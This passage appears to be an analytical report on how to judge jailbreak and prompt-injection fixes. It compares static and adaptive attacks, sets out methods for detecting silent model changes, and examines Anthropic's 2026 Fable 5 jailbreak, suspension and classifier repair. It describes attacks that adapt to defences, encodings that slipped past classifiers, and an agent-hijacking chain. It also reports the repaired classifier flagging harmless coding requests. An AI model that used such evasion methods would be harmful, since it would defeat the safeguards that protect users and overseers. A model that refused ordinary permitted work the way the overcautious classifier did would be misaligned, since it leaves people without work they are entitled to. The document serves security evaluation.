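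Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 fall between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been about 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100. Presumably some attacks had almost no chance of working however often they were repeated, while others were much more likely to work than the average.

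Earlier attempts can also affect the results of later ones. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public contest to make an email assistant reveal a secret file. None of the more than 6,000 emails succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05%. But the assistant at first read emails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval then had it read each email separately. After about 500 emails, the assistant had also written in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An attacker who sent one careful email to an assistant that had seen no earlier attacks might have had a better chance.

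A person or program that learns from each refusal has the opposite effect, because later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. This case needs a different kind of test.

### Static tests and adaptive tests

The four sets are a static test, because the tester writes them before seeing the fix. A fix that does well in a static test may do badly in an adaptive one, where the attacker revises the attacks, as happened in the Purple Problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

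Evaluations from 2026 found the same problem in newer systems. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) put Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 in front of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also tested their own defence, which turns each successful attack into a written rule and adds the relevant rules to the system prompt. The table shows attack success rates, with the relative reduction in brackets.

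| Test | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Le and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, plain harmful requests | 25.9% | 2.8% (89%) | 0.9% (96%) |
| Static, prepared attacks | 25.6% | 8.2% (68%) | 3.1% (88%) |
| Adaptive, first automated attacker | 98.0% | 97.9% (0.1%) | 17.8% (82%) |
| Adaptive, second automated attacker | 50.0% | 39.9% (20%) | 7.8% (84%) |

Llama Guard 3 looks like a strong fix on the static tests, but it gave almost no protection against the first adaptive attacker. This result may slightly exaggerate its weakness, because these attackers had a fixed number of tries at each request and the table shows only whether they eventually succeeded. The classifier might have made them need more tries without stopping them, so a tester should also record how many tries each success took.

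The new defence kept most of its effect when attacks could adapt, although they also succeeded more often against it. Attack success depended on the underlying model too. Without any defence, the first attacker succeeded 98% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 19% of the time on Kimi K3.

Static tests also overstate protection against prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each of several defences. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this difference may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the static attacks on 420 and the adaptive ones on 40 they had selected as vulnerable. Their own defence, which trains the model to check whether its next action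 serves the user's task, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for agents that use websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a malicious page. The attacker's average success rate was about 92%, both across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 for agents that can also read a page's code.

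The length of the test also matters. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a system prompt and sent ten attacks per round, revising them between rounds. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, every defence that relied on a model had leaked something but none had failed completely, so a tester who stopped there would have thought several of them fairly good. All of them eventually suffered a serious leak, the strongest at round 277.

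One defence in that study, a simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. This shows only that the filter stops word-for-word copying, because the researchers also detected leaks by searching replies for the exact secrets. A disguised secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that the paper recommends for verifying defences.

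To add an adaptive stage to the four-set test, the tester allows the same number of revisions for each set before and after the fix, then calculates the relative reduction as usual. Using more than one kind of attacker helps. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one safety classifier let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker and 19% from another, even though the second used only a thirtieth as much effort. The adaptive stage will make most fixes look worse, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The static results may be more relevant for judging how a fix affects people who copy jailbreaks from websites.

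### Indirect signs of where the change was made

A tester may also find clues to which part of the system the developer changed. If the product rejects a request before producing any text, an input filter probably blocked it. If a reply begins and then disappears, an output filter probably removed it. But an output filter can look like an input filter if the product holds back the whole reply until the check finishes. Identical wording in every refusal suggests that a separate program is responsible, though models also learn stock phrases, as Llama 2 did.

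A notice that another model has answered, like the one Fable 5's users get, is better evidence because it comes from the developer. It shows that a classifier acted on this request, but the developer may also have retrained the main model. The tester can't check this, because the main model's answer never appears.

When there is no notice, a fingerprint test may help. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge and compares a suspect service with the official one. In a test of 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of identical models. The method was designed to catch resellers that secretly supply a cheaper model. A developer that switches models only for suspicious requests would be harder to catch, since ordinary fingerprint questions would still go to the main model.

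Speed is another clue, because a fix that arrives within days is unlikely to involve retraining the main model. Dropbox's observations of OpenAI's repetition filter fit that pattern. But the developer may have begun work before a particular person's report, since somebody else could have reported the same jailbreak months earlier or an improved model could already have been due that week. A long delay is even weaker evidence, because the report may have waited in a queue.

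If a model behaves differently in the app than through the developer interface (the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model), the developer may have changed the app. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it addressed most of a set of child-safety problems by updating claude.ai's system prompt, and said it was working on the same problems in training for later models. Software using the models through the API would not normally have had that prompt. A tester who found better behaviour in the app than through the API could have guessed that the fix was in the app.

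Other differences between the two can produce the same pattern. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. The task also affects how often an attack succeeds. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. With the safeguards, it succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. Comparing an app that can use a computer with an API that only returns text would therefore be weak evidence about a fix.

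Version names are unreliable evidence of which kind of fix was applied. An unchanged name doesn't rule out retraining, since DeepSeek kept the same API name through ten documented releases in 19 months. Even when a name refers to a fixed set of weights, the developer can change a classifier, a system prompt or the rules for choosing between models without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and none stated which dated version its chatbot was running. A new name doesn't show that retraining stopped the jailbreak, because the developer may have released a new filter with the new weights, and the filter may have stopped it.

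### Detecting silent changes to a model

Researchers have found cheap ways to tell whether a model has changed when its developer hasn't announced anything. One uses log probabilities, numbers that some APIs return to show how likely the model thought each possible next token was. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe the procedure:

1. Send the model a single letter many times and ask for one token in reply.
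2. Average the log probability of each token it might have produced.
3. Do the same later, and measure how far the averages have moved.
4. Shuffle the old and new results together at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference as large as the real one. If it almost never does, the model has probably changed.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses through which a company offers a model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked several companies about the earlier changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details and two did not reply, so these changes remained unconfirmed.

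*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities, which only about 23% of the reachable endpoints on a popular marketplace returned. The method sets the model to always choose its most likely next token and searches for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. The reply to such a prompt varies between the two tokens until a tiny change to the model breaks the tie and makes the reply the same every time.

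If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints this way daily for 23 days, using five prompts with three replies each. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

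Neither method identifies what changed, because new weights, an edited system prompt and an update to the server software can all affect the results. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, was also much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer could retrain a model slightly without anyone noticing.

The methods could still give some evidence about a jailbreak fix if the tester uses them with the four sets. A new jailbreak filter would probably not block a prompt of one harmless letter or change the reply to it. So if the jailbreak stops working while the replies to these prompts stay the same, a filter is a more likely explanation than retraining. If the jailbreak stops working and the replies change on the same day, the developer more probably changed the model or its system prompt. This is an inference from how the methods work,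 since both were built to detect any change, not to tell one kind from another. The comparison also requires that the tester was monitoring the model before the fix.

A developer could deliberately defeat such monitoring. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and treat them specially, or randomly mix replies from two models. Most developers have little reason to do this for a jailbreak fix, and being caught could damage their reputation. Ordinary cost controls may cause more difficulty. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for some models on the marketplace, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

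### Fixes that look the same from outside

Developers often use several fixes together, and a tester sees only their combined effect. A company might add a text filter on the first day and retrain the model a month later. Even two simple layers are hard to separate. If the first misses a share p₁ of attacks and the second misses p₂, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

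Here r is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, r is 0 and 1% of attacks get through. If r is 0.5, because the same attacks tend to get past both layers, 5.5% get through. A tester who measures 5.5% can't tell whether the system has these two layers or a single layer that misses 5.5% of attacks.

Knowing how each layer performs alone wouldn't be enough either. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately and then together. Wherever the results were precise enough to compare, more attacks got past the full set than expected from the separate tests. The full set also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

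The developer may also treat accounts differently. OpenAI, for example, is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk, and an account that has just sent 400 attacks may well be classed as one. The retest would then show a large improvement that doesn't apply to ordinary users. With the developer's agreement, the tester can repeat part of the test from a fresh account. If the results differ, the account is probably the reason, though a gradual rollout of the fix could also explain the difference.

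Results also go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the company launched the model with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives. Someone who tested such a model at launch and again a few months later might find fewer refusals of harmless requests and more successful attacks, even though the weights had not changed. Repeating the harmless set along with the attacks helps reveal this kind of adjustment.

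Two different fixes may give identical results on every prompt tried, and more testing can't remove this difficulty. Suppose the shop takes the discount code out of the system prompt. A rival shop leaves its code in but installs an output filter that recognises the code in plain text, poems, riddles and Morse. Both bots pass all four sets and answer harmless requests normally, but a customer could still get the rival's code by using a disguise that the filter doesn't recognise. Adding stranger techniques to the fourth set makes the tester more likely to find such a disguise, but there are always more to try.

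The tester can truthfully report that both fixes stopped a wide range of the attacks tested, which is most of what a customer choosing between the two bots needs to know. The tester would have to see the system prompts or hear from the shops to learn that one shop removed its secret and the other only guarded it.

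## What developers disclose about a fix, and the Fable 5 case

Developers of large models sometimes disclose what they changed, which could show whether they patched known jailbreaks or fixed the underlying failure. A reader can check such an account for four things: what the developer changed, which attacks it tested the change on, who else tested it, and how much the change inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic's account of its June 2026 repair of Fable 5 mentions all four but gives a figure for only one.

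### Release, suspension and return

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, outside firms and the US and UK governments had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

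Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

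| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from using them |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has disabled both models for everyone |
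| June 14–16 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without reaching agreement |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic describes its repair |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

### How serious the jailbreak was

In public, officials talked more about Anthropic's conduct than about the jailbreak. One accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the export controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Fox Business also reports a far more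 serious claim about the jailbreak, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Officials offered no public evidence for this.

Anthropic's own description changed slightly. On June 12 it said it had seen the technique used to identify a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The omission mattered because, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on this kind of code, known as a proof of concept. Anthropic later found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same demonstration, which largely answers that concern, but readers of the first statement would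 not have known there was such a concern.

Amazon has said almost nothing. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about potential security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. The statement doesn't include an assessment of how serious the jailbreak was. The closest thing to Amazon's view comes from unnamed sources, who told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

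Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, gives the most detailed description of the research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After several manual steps, the output was a set of scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. Moussouris was campaigning against the export controls, but her description is consistent with Anthropic's account.

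On this evidence, the harm that Amazon demonstrated was small. It is less clear whether the technique could have done more harm. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't say whether anyone tried it on flaws that only Mythos can find.

### Reading the repair announcement

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company's announcement mentions no change to the main model. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a user may get much the same answer unless that model's own safeguards block the request. This arrangement makes sense if the answers in the report were harmless and Anthropic wants to keep people from using the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8. In that case, the classifier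 most needs testing on those harder targets.

The only figure in the announcement is that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the four-set test, this would cover the reported case and perhaps some rewordings. It leaves out several things a reader would need:

- The number of attempts. One miss in 200 attempts and 50 misses in 10,000 are both a 99.5% success rate for the filter. The true miss rate could be above 2% in the first case, but probably isn't much above 0.6% in the second.
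- The rate before the repair. If the old classifier already stopped nine attempts in ten, the new one is a smaller improvement than it sounds.
- The variants. The announcement gives no results for the same trick with other security tasks, for other tricks that hide a search for flaws inside everyday work, or for attackers who adapt to the new classifier.

An attacker could also get through a 1% gap by trying repeatedly, although Anthropic says what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help with an attack.

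Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A filter that matched only Amazon's wording would rarely do that, so the classifier probably covers a broader kind of request. But the false positives don't show that it reliably stops variants of the jailbreak, because a crude filter can block a lot of harmless work and still miss a clever rewording.

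Anthropic names one outside tester, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not CAISI's report, and the same description covers both versions, so it is no evidence that the new one is better. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its approval is more credible than a paid consultant's would be. But by June 30 the department also had a reason to present the problem as solved.

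The government's statements about lifting the controls don't specify how broadly the new classifier applies. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department as referring to its evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the department's letter to Anthropic, report for Reuters that the company agreed to work on security protocols for current and future models and to tell the government about malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

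The announcement gives no rate for the extra false positives either. Anthropic's rules, published in July, list debugging as a harmless use that the classifiers are not meant to block. Moussouris predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she says it did. She points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her post doesn't measure the effect, and its one example of an absurd block comes from the biology filter. Anthropic and Moussouris therefore agree that the repair made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

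Anthropic can measure how a fix affects legitimate use, as it did for the biology filter in August, but that notice gave no miss rate. The June notice gave a miss rate but did not report the effect on legitimate use. Readers need both figures for the same change because a developer can easily improve one by making the other worse.

### Results since the repair

Anthropic opened a programme with HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for security researchers, to collect new cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5. No results from it appear to be public as of early December 2026.

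The other outside results don't test the repair. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the bug bounty firm 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 at launch. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the test short. Hall expected the number to rise once Fable 5 returned, but 0DIN does not seem to have published a later count. Hall also blames the suspension on a jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator posted, but Anthropic and the press accounts trace the suspension to Amazon's report.

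*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* comes closer, because it includes a later model, Fable 5.1. The researchers tested Fable 5 before the repair and Fable 5.1 some months later, using the same requests and two of the same automated attacks:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all subjects | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Successful attacks, cybersecurity | 0.28% | 1.17% |
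| Attempts that got any reply | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The cybersecurity rates represent 4 and 17 successes, each in about 1,450 attempts. Both rates are low, which is reassuring because cybersecurity was the subject that caused the suspension. But the researchers used a different model to write the attacks in the second round, so they can't say how much of the increase is due to Fable 5.1. Part of the increase comes from Fable 5.1 replying more often. That doesn't explain the results for one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request once to sound more acceptable. Among attempts that got a reply, this method succeeded 0.69% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.50% on Fable 5.1, so at least some protection may have weakened between releases.

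Testing the repair would require running variants of Amazon's technique against both the old and new classifiers, with the same model behind each. Outsiders can't do this now because Anthropic has replaced the old classifier.

### The 2025 government tests

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both a patch and a broader fix. Over about a year, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked several versions of the constitutional classifiers, before and after release. They found that false statements inserted into a conversation could get harmful material past an early version, and Anthropic says it patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of vulnerability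 instead of patching the one exploit.

This is the distinction between a signature-style patch and a root-cause fix, which companies rarely draw in public. But outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how deep the change went. The post doesn't describe the old or new structure, or give success rates for related attacks before and after the change. It also says that the testers had recently used automated software to develop another effective universal jailbreak from a weaker one, but not whether they did so before or after the restructuring.

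The merged filter that Anthropic described in January 2026 may be the same change or a continuation of it, since the filter was built to stop the kinds of attack the government testers had used. This is only an inference, and the filter's figures also come from Anthropic.

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AISI in-depth access, including non-public details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings and doesn't assess the fixes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says the jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture. Anthropic had given the class of vulnerability, not the jailbreak's severity, as its reason for the restructuring, and had not said "entire".

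CyberScoop also summarises OpenAI's account of the same programme. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. Scoring the severity of each flaw separately would have missed this. AISI tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from May to August 2025. The article gives no details of what OpenAI changed in response, so readers can't judge the fix.

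### What privileged access adds

Both companies gave government testers things that ordinary users never see, and each can answer a question that outside testing leaves open.

| Access | What it can settle | Why outside tests can't |
|---|---|---|
| The model without its safeguards | Whether the developer changed the main model or only the filters | A filter may hide the main model's answer |
| Classifier scores | Whether a filter blocked an attack easily or only just | Both look like the same block |
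| Design documents and content rules | Whether an answer is a mistake or something the developer meant to allow, and which routes a filter covers | A tester sees the answer but not the rule |
| Early prototypes | Whether one particular change caused the improvement | A finished release may combine several changes |

A tester who has unprotected versions of a model from before and after a fix can run the jailbreak on both. If it works equally well on both but fails in the full product, the fix is in the filters. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an easy version and adapt it to harder ones. It also supplied "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse harmful requests. Comparing their answers with the jailbroken model's shows how much disguising a request worsens the answer, which matters for judging the jailbreak's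 severity.

Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5. After a repair, it scores the reported jailbreak at 0.97, but 20 rewordings score between 0.51 and 0.58. An outside tester who sees only the 21 blocks thinks the fix covers rewordings, while a tester who can see the scores knows that one more small change would probably get through. Scores also make attacks easier to improve, so testers who use them will find jailbreaks faster than ordinary attackers. They should report which results depended on seeing the scores.

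Documents from before the Fable 5 dispute would have been especially useful, because people disagreed about whether the model should have helped at all. Moussouris saw a legitimate defensive request, and the government saw a bypass. Anthropic's internal rules from that time could have shown how the classifier was supposed to handle such a request, whereas the rules it published in July show what it intended after the complaint.

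Prototypes let testers compare two versions that differ in one respect and find weaknesses before the public is exposed to them. CAISI's test of the old and new Fable 5 safeguards could have used such a comparison to measure how broadly the fix worked. If it did, the results are not public.

Even with this access, testers can only sample attacks. Anthropic found that close, repeated contact, at times daily, helped testers discover more complex vulnerabilities. But companies provide the access voluntarily, and a tester who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it publicly.

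### What a public notice should contain

A good notice would give readers enough information to judge a fix without having to trust the developer's adjectives. Anthropic's published account of Fable 5 would be a reasonable start:

| What a notice should state | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The model found vulnerabilities and once showed how to exploit one | How often the technique worked |
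| What changed | A new classifier | Whether the main model changed too |
| Success rates before and after, for the reported attack and for variants | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | The earlier rate, the number of attempts and all results for variants |
| Who retested it and what they found | CAISI's opinion, in Anthropic's words | CAISI's method and results |
| What it cost users | More harmless coding requests flagged | How many more |
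| What remains possible | A very small share of attempts gets limited information | Whether any known variants still work |

The notice should also give the exact versions of the model and safeguards. Most of the details missing from the Fable 5 account are counts or rates, and publishing them would not have revealed how to carry out the attack.

Developers can object that even publishing numbers about a fix helps attackers. If a notice reports that a fix works well in English and badly in another language, attackers will switch languages. Anthropic points out that people can sometimes build software exploits from a public vulnerability report or by studying a patch. A developer may also fear the political consequences of being open, especially after a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led to its best models being taken off the market for over two weeks.

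The objection is stronger for some fixes than for others. The shop that took its discount code out of the system prompt can publish everything, including the customer's poem request, because its bot no longer has a code to reveal. If the rival shop published the list of disguises its filter recognises, customers would know which ones to avoid. Secrecy therefore protects narrow patches most, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer that discloses nothing is protecting a good fix or hiding a weak one.

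A trusted tester could solve much of this problem. The developer would give the tester the old and new systems and the original report. The tester would run the four sets of attacks and the harmless requests on both systems, include an adaptive stage, and publish the results for each set along with its level of access. Only the tester and the developer would have the prompts. If one set still succeeded often, the tester could delay publishing that result to give the developer time to respond.

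Testers already publish useful results without revealing attacks. Computer Weekly reports AISI's finding that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months for some models, though testers still broke every system. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long public contest in February 2025 with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. These figures measure how hard a whole system is to break. To certify a particular fix, a tester would also have to compare results on variants of the jailbreak before and after the fix.

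CNAS proposes government assessments that would work similarly, with CAISI and the National Security Agency running them and deciding what could safely become public. Government agencies have the expertise and can handle secrets, but in the Fable 5 case the government was also a party to the dispute. A private tester paid by the developer would have a different conflict of interest. Using two testers with different funders would help, as would a rule that the developer can't veto an unfavourable result.

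Independent confirmation matters even when a company publishes a lot. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's launch document. Some depended on internal testing tools or on settings that the public API does not offer. The analysis calls such practices common in the industry and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models. A certificate from a tester with access to those tools would be stronger evidence than a longer announcement from the company. The certificate should expire when the developer changes the model or the classifier.
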